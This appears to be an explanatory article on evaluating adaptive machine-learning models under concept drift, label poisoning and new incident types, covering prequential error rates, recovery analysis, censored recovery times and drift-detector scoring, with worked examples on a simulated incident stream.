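# Evaluating adaptive learners under drift, poisoning and unseen incident types

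## What is being tested when a model keeps learning?

An adaptive learner is a machine-learning model that keeps updating from incoming data while people use it. Developers train most models on past examples, measure their errors on examples they set aside, and then leave the models unchanged. This works well as long as new cases resemble old ones. But spam, payment fraud and faults in computer services soon change, and in such fields a fixed model tends to lose accuracy. An adaptive learner receives its data as a stream, which is a time-ordered sequence of examples. Each example has an input x (say, the error code and response time in a fault report) and, sooner or later, a label y (the type of fault it turned out to be).

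Builders often test such learners in simulation. They change the data partway through, feed the learner false examples, or present a kind of case it has never seen. Simulation is useful because the experimenter knows what changed and when. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that the times of change are usually unknown in recordings of real streams. Without those times, an evaluator cannot tell whether a learner reacted in time.

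### Why one fixed test set is not enough

A fixed test set evaluates one version of a model under one set of conditions, but with an adaptive learner both the model and the conditions change. The model at record 5,000 differs from the model at record 100, and the test examples may come from conditions that no longer exist. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) therefore rejects a single split into training and test data for online models. Cross-validation, which tests on each random portion of the data in turn, does not help either. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) notes that it mixes up the time order, so a model could train on later records and be tested on earlier ones.

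One fix is to test at regular intervals on a holdout set that the evaluator keeps renewing. This gives a good estimate if the set matches current conditions, which is hard to ensure with real data but easy with a simulator that can generate new records on demand. However, Haug and colleagues warn that periodic tests can miss short-lived conditions. They also collected the accuracies that different papers had reported for the same standard decision tree on the same data set, Covertype. These ranged from 66.83% to 80.34%, which they attributed to differing evaluation strategies and unspecified details.

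### Prequential evaluation, step by step

The most common procedure for streams is prequential evaluation (from "predictive sequential"), also called test-then-train. Every record serves first as a test case and only then as training material:

1. The input of the next record arrives and the learner predicts its label.
2. The evaluator compares the prediction with the true label and notes a loss of 1 for an error or 0 for a correct answer.
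3. The learner trains on the record.
4. The procedure returns to step 1 with the updated model.

A simple example is a learner that stores the most recent label for each error code and predicts that label when the code appears again. For new codes, it predicts "network". Between records 3 and 4, the meaning of a time-out changes from a network fault to a database fault.

| Record | Error code | Prediction | True type | Loss | Error rate so far | Error rate, last three |
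|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time-out | network | network | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | bad password | network | login | 1 | 1/2 | – |
| 3 | time-out | network | network | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | time-out | network | database | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | time-out | database | database | 0 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Step 2 must come before step 3, because a learner that trained on each record before being tested on it would score five out of five, and the table would not show how it performs on unseen records. A fixed test set of records 1 to 3 would also mislead. After record 5, the learner would get two of those three wrong because it has learned the new meaning of a time-out.

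The last two columns average the same losses over different stretches. With $e_k$ for the loss on record k, the error rate over the whole stream up to record i, and the rate over a sliding window of the last w records, are

$$P_e(i)=\frac{1}{i}\sum_{k=1}^{i}e_k, \qquad P_w(i)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i}e_k .$$

The whole-stream average always includes the untrained model's errors, and it reacts slowly to change. Suppose a learner errs on 5% of the first 4,000 records and, after a change, on 25%. After 500 more records, the error rate over a 500-record window is 25%, but the whole-stream average is only about 7%. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, found this problem when they fed prequential error rates to a standard change detector. Over four simulated streams and two learners, the detector missed the change in seven of the eight combinations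 when it used the whole-stream average. With sliding windows, or with weights that shrink as losses age, it found the change in all but a few runs.

An error rate measured over a short window is noisy because it is based on few records. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues calculate that, in the worst case, a window of 1,000 independent records fixes the error rate to within about three percentage points either way at 95% confidence, and that narrowing this to one percentage point takes 10,000. Longer windows give steadier estimates but are slower to reflect a change. No window length is right for every purpose, so a published score needs to be reported with its window length.

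Accuracy on a stream also depends on the mix of cases. A learner that is right on 90% of network faults and 60% of database faults scores 84% when network faults make up four-fifths of the stream and 66% when they make up one-fifth, although neither the learner nor the meaning of any report has changed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend tracking measures that do not depend on the mix, such as recall, the share of each type's cases that the learner identifies. They also stress that labels often arrive late (a bank may confirm a fraud only after weeks) or for only some cases, and that scoring only the labelled cases can then bias the result.

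### Kinds of drift

Researchers describe the state of the world at time t by the joint distribution $p_t(x,y)$, which they call a concept. It splits into two factors:

$$p_t(x,y)=p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x).$$

The factor p(x) gives the frequency of each input, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. Concept drift is any change in the joint distribution over time. In real drift, p(y|x) changes, so the same report now has a different correct label. In virtual drift, only p(x) changes. For example, more reports may come from the mobile app, but each report still means what it meant before. The survey by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues lists several conflicting uses of "virtual drift", and some authors apply the term to any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) also changes.

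An evaluator can detect a change in p(x) without labels, but needs them to detect a change in p(y|x) alone, because the inputs look the same as before. Virtual drift, in which only p(x) changes, can still hurt performance. A learner that has seen few app reports may do badly once they become common, even if the correct answers haven't changed.

Drift also differs in how it unfolds. Abrupt drift replaces the old concept between one record and the next, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In gradual drift, the two concepts alternate and the new one appears more and more often, as when a reader moves from news about houses to news about holiday homes but keeps going back to the houses for a while. Incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Recurring drift brings back an earlier concept. *Learning under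 Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim for the first three patterns as a small drop in accuracy and a fast recovery, and the aim for recurring drift as quickly finding the best match among past concepts.

Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, even in formulas. Let the weight $\alpha_j$ rise from 0 to 1 during the transition from an old concept $D_0$ to a new one $D_1$. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write incremental drift as the mixture $(1-\alpha_j)D_0+\alpha_jD_1$, and gradual drift as a random choice between $D_0$ and $D_1$ for each record. But if the simulator chooses independently for each record, picking $D_1$ with probability $\alpha_j$, each record follows exactly the mixture distribution, and no statistical test can distinguish the two streams. Webb,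 Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, accept that the categories overlap. An experimenter who wants true intermediate concepts has to change the rule itself, for instance by raising in small steps the response time above which a reply counts as a database fault.

### False labels and new types in the same notation

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to damage or steer the learner. The world keeps its distribution p(x,y), but the learner trains on a different one. If an attacker falsifies a randomly chosen share ε of the labels and leaves the inputs alone, the learner receives labels from

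$$q(y\mid x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p(y\mid x)+\varepsilon\,a(y\mid x),$$

where a(y|x) describes the attacker's choice of false label. This has the same form as the mixture for gradual drift. From the training data alone, a poisoned stream can look like the early part of a real change, and what separates the two is whether the right answers have in fact moved. Record 4 in the table makes the point on a small scale. Had its label "database" been false, the simple learner would have stored it just the same and then misjudged record 5. Korycki and Krawczyk maintained in 2020 that existing drift detectors could not distinguish real drift from an attacker's imitation of it, and they noted that an attack may also work the other way and slow down adaptation to a real change. How much damage 5% of false labels can do depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants;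 NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks along similar lines.

A new type of case changes the set of possible labels. Webb and colleagues treat this as a special case of drift, in which a label y has probability zero at first and a positive probability later. A classifier with five possible labels is wrong on every record of a sixth type, however well it has learned the other five, until it gains a sixth label or a way to decline to answer.

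### The running example

The running example is a simulated stream of 10,000 incident records, each reporting a problem in an online service. Five incident types are known from the start: network, login, database, storage and payment faults. Labels arrive without delay, and the sliding window covers 500 records.

At record 4,000, two error codes swap meanings. Before then, a time-out indicates a network fault and a refused connection indicates a database fault; afterwards, the reverse is true. Each code accounts for a tenth of the records, so the correct answer changes for a fifth of the records from that point on. This is abrupt real drift confined to part of the inputs. Because the two codes remain equally common, p(x) and the mix of incident types stay the same, so a change in the mix cannot cause a fall in accuracy at this point. Real services seldom change this neatly, but the swap is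 useful because it isolates one kind of drift. Webb and colleagues designed some of their test streams on the same principle, with an abrupt change in p(y|x) and a constant p(x).

From record 7,000 onward, a sixth type, expired security certificates, makes up one record in ten, or about 300 in all. The five older types keep their relative proportions in the remaining records. Finally, the simulator falsifies between none and 5% of the labels, at most 500. It must keep both the true label of each record, for scoring, and the delivered label, for training. If 5% of the labels were falsified, scoring against the delivered labels would give a learner that was right on every record only 95%, and would reward a learner that reproduced the attacker's errors.

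Some of this is left to chance. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so that the same seed reproduces the same run. Here it fixes the following:

- the draw and order of the records, including which of the later ones belong to the sixth type
- which labels the simulator falsifies, and what it puts in their place
- the learner's own random choices, such as its starting weights

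Changing the seed does not alter the two change points, the exchange of meanings or the share of false labels, which are the same in every run. Even a hundred seeds would therefore provide no evidence about a change at record 2,000. Other designs vary different things between runs. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle a real data set and inject the drift at a random point in each run, and in one of the streams of Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, a new seed generated the second concept. Ten seeds can therefore cover quite different amounts of variation, depending on the design.

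### Three claims behind one accuracy figure

A builder who reports that a learner "adapts well" on this stream may mean that it recovers from change, resists false data, or copes with incident types it has not seen. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these claims. Suppose three learners each make 500 routine errors. Learner A does not relearn the two error codes until about record 5,500 and makes 300 more errors in the meantime. Learner B relearns them almost immediately but learns from enough false labels to make 300 extra errors scattered through the stream. Learner C relearns the codes quickly and resists the false labels, but it files all 300 certificate faults under the five old types. Each finishes with 800 errors and an accuracy of 92%.

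The differences are large for someone choosing between them. A's windowed error rate rises after record 4,000 and then falls, which a recovery measure would detect. B's weakness is visible only in comparison with a run on clean labels. C's recall on the sixth type is zero, but even in the final 3,000 records this lowers accuracy by only ten points, which an observer could easily attribute to a generally harder stretch of data.

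The claims are also in tension. Haug and colleagues observe that noise and drift both look like behaviour that is new to the model. So do false labels and the first few cases of a new incident type. A learner that changes its rule after one contrary label recovers from real drift fastest but is also the easiest to poison. One that waits for fifty contrary labels is harder to poison, but it keeps giving the old answer until the fiftieth arrives.

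## How is recovery from an injected drift measured?

In the running example, two error codes swap meanings at record 4,000. The learner's accuracy falls and, if the learner adapts, rises again. To measure how long recovery took, an evaluator has to decide what accuracy counts as recovered. The accuracy before the change is a poor guide because the new concept may be harder or easier to learn than the old one. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, note that a single stream lacks a proper baseline. Their method, recovery analysis, provides one by running the same learner on three streams.

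### Three streams and one learner

Stream A follows the old concept from start to finish and stream B follows the new one. Both are stationary, meaning that their distributions do not change. Stream C begins like A and ends like B. For each position t, the experimenter takes C's record from A with probability λ(t) and from B otherwise, where

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(4(t-t_0)/w\right)} .$$

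This is an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve that falls from 1 to 0. At its midpoint $t_0$, A and B are equally likely. The width $w$ controls the speed of the change. About 88% of records come from A at $t_0-w/2$, and about 12% at $t_0+w/2$. A large $w$ gives gradual drift, as defined earlier. As $w$ shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a step, which is the abrupt drift of the running example, where $t_0$ is record 4,000.

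The learner trains from scratch on each stream, and the evaluator plots its prequential accuracy as A(t) and B(t) on the pure streams and C(t) on the mixed stream. A(t) and B(t) rise and level off at A\* and B\*, the learner's best accuracy on each concept. C(t) follows A(t) until the drift begins, drops, and may then climb to B\*. Shaker and Hüllermeier treat B\* as the ceiling in the long run, since a learner that spent half its time on the old concept should not end up more accurate than one trained only on the new concept.

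Suppose accuracy on C climbs back to 0.80 and stays there. If the learner also levels off at 0.80 on B, it has adapted fully and the new concept is harder. If it reaches 0.88 on B, it has not fully adapted, even though its curve for C is the same. Because the baseline is specific to the learner, a weak learner that never gets beyond 0.60 on B can count as recovered at a low accuracy, so recovery figures should always appear next to A\* and B\*.

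Shaker and Hüllermeier prefer prequential evaluation to alternating blocks of training and testing, because a learner that stops updating during the test blocks may appear to react to drift more slowly than it would in use. They also advise using streams long enough for the curves to level off and averaging the curves over many repetitions with reshuffled data.

### Making A and B from real data

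A simulator can generate both pure streams directly. With real data, the experimenter needs two data sets with the same inputs and the same kind of output. One ready-made pair records chemical measurements and quality ratings for red wines and for white wines, so that C becomes a move from rating reds to rating whites. Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest several ways to get a pair out of one data set:

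- split it on a two-valued attribute and delete that attribute, which turns it into a hidden context
- keep the inputs but predict a different attribute in each stream
- copy the data and alter the copy, for instance by inverting its labels or reordering its inputs.

Shuffling each stream then makes it stationary. The resulting semi-synthetic stream combines real records with a change at a known time, but loses some realism.

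### Duration and maximum loss

Two numbers summarise the curves. Let $t_1$ be the time at which C(t) drops below 95% of A(t), $t_2$ the time at which it regains 95% of B(t), and T the length of the stream. Then

$$\text{duration}=\frac{t_2-t_1}{T},\qquad \text{maximum loss}=\max_t\frac{\min\{A(t),B(t)\}-C(t)}{\min\{A(t),B(t)\}} .$$

For the running example, let the simulator leave out the certificate faults and the false labels, so that the swap is the only change in the 10,000 records. Suppose the learner settles at 0.90 on A and 0.88 on B. The two thresholds are then 0.855 and 0.836. Accuracy on C falls below 0.855 at record 4,050, bottoms out at 0.55 and regains 0.836 at record 4,900. This gives

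$$\text{duration}=\frac{4{,}900-4{,}050}{10{,}000}=0.085,\qquad \text{maximum loss}=\frac{0.88-0.55}{0.88}=0.375 .$$

The swap alone cannot explain the minimum accuracy of 0.55. The correct answer changed for only a fifth of the records, so a learner that had kept all its old rules would still be right at least 70% of the time. This learner must also have lost rules that were still valid, which can happen when a learner discards much of its model after detecting a change.

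### How much accuracy is attainable during the drift?

In a gradual drift, some drop is unavoidable, because records from both concepts arrive together. Shaker and Hüllermeier work out a level that the best available model can at least reach. Take the model that the learner built on A and apply it to C. At time t, a share λ(t) of the records comes from A, and on these its accuracy is A\*. Nothing is known about its accuracy on the rest, so they assume the worst case of zero, for a total of λ(t)A\*. The same argument for the model built on B gives (1 − λ(t))B\*. Whoever picks the better of the two models at each moment therefore achieves at least

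$$L(t)=\max\{\lambda(t)A^{*},\;(1-\lambda(t))B^{*}\} .$$

If the swap in the example were gradual, this bound would be 0.45 at the midpoint, and a learner at 0.55 would exceed it. The bound is loose, though, because a model trained on A still gets many answers right on B when four-fifths of the answers are the same. For regression, where the learner predicts a number, Shaker and Hüllermeier tighten the bound by measuring how each model performs on the other stream. Doing the same here, with an accuracy of 0.70 for the old rules on B, raises the midpoint value to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80, so a learner at 0.55 now looks poor.

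With an abrupt swap, the bound drops immediately from 0.90 to 0.88. Almost any learner will fall below it for a while, because the bound assumes that the right model is available at once.

### What the case study found

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared six learners on real and synthetic data at three speeds of drift. The width w was about 24% of the stream for slow drift, about 10% for moderate drift and zero for abrupt drift.

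Only IBLStreams, which stores past examples and predicts from the most similar ones, recovered in every experiment. An adaptive Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that replaces branches when their errors rise, recovered on only one of four real datasets. That dataset had 8,124 mushroom records, and the tree's performance dropped drastically before recovering when the labels "edible" and "poisonous" were swapped. The tree never recovered on 683 breast cancer records, 5,473 page-layout records with five classes, or 20,000 images of letters with 26 classes. The authors attribute these failures to the amount of data a tree needs to rebuild itself, which grows with the number of classes. That is plausible, since the tree recovered on a synthetic five-class stream of 125,000 records, but they did not run longer versions of the streams where it failed.

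On the five-class synthetic stream, IBLStreams lost more accuracy the faster the drift was. When it detects a change, it deletes stored examples in proportion to its error rate, and Shaker and Hüllermeier suspect that an abrupt drift made it delete almost all of them.

Recovery also depended on the direction of the change. FLEXFIS, a learner based on fuzzy rules, recovered when a regression task became easier but not when the same two tasks came in the opposite order. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) cautions for a similar reason that recovery measures, which are based on accuracy, also reflect the data and may reveal little about how well a learner detects drift. As for the ranking, IBLStreams is Shaker and Hüllermeier's own earlier method, and they present the study as an illustration of recovery analysis rather than proof that any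 learner is superior.

### Stream length, windows and thresholds

Duration is a share of the whole stream, so it depends on the stream's length. A recovery that takes 850 records has a duration of 0.085 in a stream of 10,000 records, but 0.0425 in a stream of 20,000. Counting the records needed for recovery avoids this dependence. *NOMAD* (2025), which describes a system for choosing among models as data arrive, reports recovery on network-intrusion data as a count, from 200 to 700 events depending on the severity of the drift.

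Both measures also depend on the length of the window over which the evaluator averages accuracy. Suppose the learner is right on 52% of the first 460 records after the swap and on 88% from then on. A 500-record window produces almost exactly the curve in the example, with a minimum of about 0.55 and a return to 0.836 near record 4,900. By then the learner has been back at 88% for 440 records, but the window still contains some of its earlier mistakes. A 100-record window over the same predictions puts the return near record 4,550. Duration falls to about 0.054, and maximum loss rises to 0.41.

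A long window can hide much of a brief drop in accuracy. If accuracy is 22% for 250 records and 88% afterwards, the 500-record average falls no lower than 55%, whereas the 100-record average falls to 22%, a maximum loss of 0.75. Shaker and Hüllermeier used windows of 25 records for the breast cancer data and 500 for the synthetic streams, so their loss figures are easier to compare between learners than between data sets.

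Short windows are noisy. For a learner with a true accuracy of 0.90, the average over 100 records falls below 0.855 by chance about 7% of the time, so the curve may cross the threshold long before any drift. With 500 records, this happens well under 1% of the time. A noisy curve can also touch the recovery threshold once and fall back, so an evaluator can require accuracy to stay above the threshold for a fixed number of records. *High-level Stream Processing* (2024) uses a similar rule for computing systems recovering from faults, and counts a system as recovered only when its measurements have stayed within 15% of normal for at least 160 seconds.

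The 95% threshold can miss a small drift. If the swap had affected one record in 25 instead of one in five, a learner that never relearned the codes would stay at about 0.86. That is above 0.855, so its duration would be zero.

### Measuring recovery without pure streams

Often an experimenter has one stream with a known change point but no pure versions of the two concepts. In this case, Haug and colleagues use the period before the drift as the baseline. They measure deterioration as the difference in mean performance between a window before the drift and one after it, and restoration time as the number of steps until performance returns to its average before the drift. In the running example this average is 0.90, so a learner that levels off at 0.88, the best it can do on the new concept, would never count as restored. If the new concept were easier than the old one, the learner would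 count as restored before it had finished adapting.

Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021), in *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, take the baseline from the learner's later performance instead. Their measure, sample restoration, applies to learners that process the stream in blocks, or chunks. The evaluator finds the chunk with the lowest accuracy after the drift, takes the highest accuracy reached from then on, and sets the threshold at a fraction p of that peak. With $c_i$ for the size of chunk i and $t_r$ for the first chunk from the minimum onwards that reaches the threshold, sample restoration is

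$$SR(p)=\sum_{i=0}^{t_r}c_i ,$$

counted from the start of the drift. The result is a number of records, so it does not shrink when the stream gets longer. Kozal and colleagues used it to test a method that switches to small chunks after a drift. In a preliminary test, they had found that a learner needed roughly the same number of updates to recover whatever the chunk size, so large chunks used up more records. With abrupt drift, their method cut sample restoration by around half in the best cases.

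A weakness of this measure is that every learner eventually reaches 95% of its own peak accuracy. A learner that falls to 0.55 and never exceeds 0.60 needs to reach only 0.57, and may recover by this measure sooner than a learner that climbs to 0.88. Sample restoration therefore needs to be reported with peak accuracy.

In *Classifiers for Concept-drifting Data Streams*, Brzezinski and Stefanowski argue that recovery analysis requires known drifts, and that a separate recovery time makes it hard to choose between learners. They propose a single score instead, an accuracy that gives more weight to predictions made soon after a drift. A drift detector, running independently of the learners, signals the change. The weight then declines logarithmically to 1 over d records, where d is the average distance between earlier drifts, and the user sets the average weight over that period. In their example,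 Online Bagging beats Dynamic Weighted Majority on ordinary accuracy, by 88.59% to 87.37%. With an average weight of 3 after drifts, Dynamic Weighted Majority leads by 87.38% to 87.12%. The score suits users who can quantify how much slow reactions matter to them, but the ranking depends on the weight they choose and on the detector.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also computes a combined score, for agents that learn from rewards, from performance before and after the change, performance at the end, recovery time and recovery gain. Reporting these components separately is useful because gain alone does not establish recovery. An agent that climbs from 0.55 to 0.70 may still be far below the level it should reach. In the paper's experiments with three learning algorithms in a simple grid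 world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part of the environment the experimenters altered.

### Runs that never recover

If a learner never regains 95% of B, $t_2$ does not exist and duration is undefined. Leaving such runs out of the average favours learners that fail often. Suppose one learner recovers in all ten runs of the example, with a median of 900 records after the swap. Another recovers in only four, after 300, 400, 500 and 600 records. If its six failed runs are excluded, the second learner has a median of 450 records and looks twice as fast as the first.

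Statisticians call an unfinished observation of this kind right-censored. The recovery time is unknown but longer than the observation period, here 6,000 records. For the second learner, the correct statement is that 40% of runs recovered within 600 records and the median recovery time is more than 6,000. An evaluator who needs an average can count each unrecovered run as 6,000 and state this, which gives a lower limit on the true mean of (300 + 400 + 500 + 600 + 6 × 6,000)/10 = 3,780 records. In the full running example, the observation would have to end at record 7,000, when the certificate faults begin.

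If the drift comes at a different point in each run, the observation periods differ in length and a simple percentage no longer works. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical statistics, handles this case. It estimates the share of runs that are still unrecovered after t records as

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs recover at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs were still under observation and unrecovered just before. Suppose that, out of ten runs, two recover after 300 records, one stream ends at 500 without recovery, and one run recovers after 600. The estimate falls to 0.8 at 300 records and to 0.8 × 6/7, or about 0.69, at 600.

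The estimate assumes that the censored runs would have recovered at the same rate as the others. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), a study of robot control, mishandles censored attempts in two ways. It plots Kaplan–Meier curves for the time a robot needs to get back on course after a disturbance, but reports the median over uncensored attempts only, which leaves out those that ran out of time. It also censors attempts that fail within half a second of the disturbance. These are known failures, and treating them as unfinished recoveries makes the robot look more resilient than it was.

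Averaged curves can hide failures. If half the runs recover immediately and half never do, the mean curve settles midway between the two groups and matches neither. Averaging reshuffled runs therefore works best when the evaluator also reports how many recovered.

### Recovery complexity in test-time adaptation

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, define recovery time to account for failed and temporary recoveries. In test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps updating from new inputs without receiving their labels. It minimises a proxy loss computed from the inputs alone, such as the uncertainty of its predictions. Reducing this loss is meant to reduce the model's real errors too.

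Let $E_u$ be the model's excess loss at time u, meaning its real loss minus that of a target model. After a change at time 1, the recovery complexity is

$$\tau(\epsilon,\delta)=\inf\Big\{t:\ \sup_{u\ge t}P(E_u>\epsilon)\le\delta\Big\} .$$

The recovery time τ is the earliest time from which the chance of an excess loss above ε stays at or below δ. A brief return to good performance does not count. If 60% of runs never recover, τ is infinite for any δ below 0.6, which means the result still reflects the failed runs. However, the target model is the one that minimises the proxy loss near the starting point, so a model can match it and still make many errors if the proxy is poor.

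Zhou and colleagues prove how fast recovery can be. Let α measure how well the proxy's gradient (the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters) agrees with that of the real loss, and let ζ measure the remaining mismatch. Let m be the number of inputs per update, and let κ ≥ 1 grow as successive inputs become more alike. For changes large enough to require adaptation, any method that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs a time of at least the order of

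$$\frac{\kappa}{m\,\alpha\left(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\right)^2} .$$

A simple method that makes one gradient update per batch needs at most the order of

$$\frac{\kappa}{m\,\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta+\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

where Δ is the largest size of change that the analysis allows. When ζ is zero, the two expressions agree except for constants and the logarithm. Halving the agreement α then roughly quadruples the recovery time, while doubling the batch halves it. The upper bound holds only if ζ is small relative to the target accuracy, and the proofs assume that the proxy loss has a simple bowl shape near the starting point, which is a strong assumption for a deep network.

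The experiments tested recovery time only on an artificial problem with a single parameter, whose best value jumped from 0 to 3. Over 100 runs, the average recovery time fell from 322 steps to 77 and then 19 as α rose from 0.05 to 0.10 and then 0.20, close to the predicted factor of four per doubling. The formula omits constant factors, so it predicts how recovery time scales but not the number of steps, and in several settings the measured time was slightly above the calculated upper bound (322 steps against 312, for example).

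Zhou and colleagues measured gradient agreement and the gain in accuracy from adaptation on three standard data sets of corrupted images, but they did not measure recovery time. Tent, an established method, improved accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points on average. The gain was largest on the data set with the weakest agreement, so agreement did not predict the size of the gain from one data set to another. The sign of the agreement was more informative. When they ordered one data set to place similar images close together, agreement turned slightly negative and Tent lowered accuracy by almost 13 points.

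## How are drift alarms scored, and why do the scores disagree?

Many adaptive learners rely on a drift detector, a procedure that monitors the stream or the learner's errors for signs that the data have changed and raises an alarm when it finds them. A late alarm prolongs the loss of accuracy, and a false one can make the learner discard rules that were still valid. Evaluators therefore score the alarms separately, by comparing where they occur in the stream with where the data are known to have changed.

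### Delay, false alarms and missed drifts

Most studies start from some version of these measures:

- mean time to detect (MTD), the average number of records between a drift and the alarm that detects it, leaving out missed drifts
- mean time between false alarms (MTFA), the average number of records from one false alarm to the next
- missed detection rate (MDR), the share of drifts that the detector misses.

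Haug and colleagues point out that each measure is easy to optimise on its own. A detector that raises an alarm at every record misses nothing, and one that stays silent has no false alarms. The mean time ratio combines all three:

$$\text{MTR}=\frac{\text{MTFA}}{\text{MTD}}\times(1-\text{MDR}) .$$

A higher ratio is better. Suppose an evaluator runs the running example ten times with the swap at record 4,000 as the only change. The detector finds the swap in eight runs, after 200 records on average, and its false alarms are 3,000 records apart. Its ratio is (3,000/200) × 0.8 = 12.

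The ratio is unreliable when false alarms are rare. MTFA is measured from the intervals between false alarms, so a detector that gives none, or only one, has no score. With exactly two, the score depends on a single interval. If they are 100 records apart, the MTFA is 100, whereas a detector with five false alarms spaced 1,500 records apart has an MTFA of 1,500 and, other things being equal, a ratio 15 times higher.

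### The same detectors on different classifiers

Most detectors see only whether each prediction was right or wrong, so their input depends on the classifier that makes the predictions. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three well-known detectors on one synthetic stream with gradual drift and changed only the classifier. ADWIN compares older and newer stretches of a window whose length it adjusts, CUSUM adds up deviations until they pass a threshold, and DDM looks for a significant rise in the error rate. The mean time ratios were as follows:

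| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and last with a Hoeffding tree. Nearly all of the difference comes from false alarms, which were 238,456 records apart on average with Naive Bayes and 1,408 with the Hoeffding tree. DDM ranked first with Naive Bayes despite a published missed-detection rate of 0.7. The published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so recomputing DDM's score from 0.7 gives 26.6 instead of 29.6. The published scores fit a stream with nine drifts, of which DDM missed six and ADWIN missed four. ADWIN also reacted five times faster, but scored about a third as much because it gave false alarms more often.

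DDM missed seven of nine drifts when used with the adaptive tree. One plausible reason is that this tree replaces failing branches by itself, so the rise in errors may fade before DDM reacts.

### Which alarms count as correct?

All these measures need a rule for matching alarms to drifts. The usual rule counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a fixed number of records after the drift, called the detection window. Iovine and colleagues call the first alarm in the window a true detection, any further alarm in the same window a repeated alarm, and any alarm outside it a false alarm. An alarm set off by a burst of poisoned labels would also count as false under this rule, because only the injected drift is listed as a drift.

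They then define a score that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$M_1=\text{TDR}\times(1-\text{FAR})\times\left(1-\frac{\text{MTD}}{\text{window length}}\right) .$$

TDR is the share of drifts detected. FAR is false alarms divided by the sum of true and false alarms, so repeated alarms are not penalized. A detector that finds no drift scores zero, and one with no false alarms still gets a defined score.

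Suppose a detector in the running example raises alarms at records 2,100, 4,150, 4,320 and 4,700. The scores depend heavily on the window:

| | Window of 500 records | Window of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| True detection | 4,150 | 4,150 |
| Repeated alarms | 4,320 | 4,320 and 4,700 |
| False alarms | 2,100 and 4,700 | 2,100 |
| False share of all alarms (Haug and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| False share without repeats (Iovine and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
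| False alarms per 1,000 records (Cerqueira and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $M_1$ | 0.233 | 0.425 |
| Mean time ratio | 17.3 | undefined |

Doubling the window nearly doubles $M_1$ even if the detector's behavior is unchanged. The last three false-alarm measures in the table also have similar names in the literature. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) adds another measure, the share of drift-free batches that the detector flags. This is the closest to the ordinary false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that a system flags. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a stream without batches has no natural count of the moments when a detector correctly raised no alarm.

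False alarms also accumulate with the number of checks. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one is 79%. Prati and de Faria found that a threshold meant for a single check produced a false alarm in 8% to 68% of drift-free runs, depending on how much past data the detector averaged over. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, using detectors that compare inputs. One of them, the population stability index, which compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance differences from the reference data produce an average index of about 9/50 = 0.18 per feature, close to the alarm threshold of 0.2, and Singh's detector checked 14 features. Evaluators can find such problems only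 by including runs without drift.

### A window as long as the observer's memory

Iovine and colleagues argue that detectors should first be studied with a standard classifier, because the choice of classifier matters so much. Their classifier, Sliding Heatmap, divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common label among recent records in the same cell. It stores exactly the last W records. They also set the detection window to W, because W records after an abrupt drift, all the stored records are from after the change.

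Setting the deadline at W records has some logic, because once the buffer holds only new records, the classifier has adapted as far as it can and its errors should no longer signal the change. But the deadline then depends on the classifier's memory, not on how quickly a user needs to know. An alarm after 400 records uses 80% of the allowed time when W is 500 and 20% when W is 2,000. Iovine and colleagues measure a detector's stability by how much $M_1$ varies between versions of Sliding Heatmap. Some of those versions differ in W, so this variation reflects changes in both the error signal and the deadline. Also scoring all versions against one fixed deadline would separate the two.

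For gradual drift, the window still starts at the onset. If the transition lasts longer than W, an alarm late in the transition counts as false, even though the data are still changing. Iovine and colleagues found lower scores on gradual drifts and attributed them to the lack of a sudden change in performance, but a window shorter than the transition would also lower the scores.

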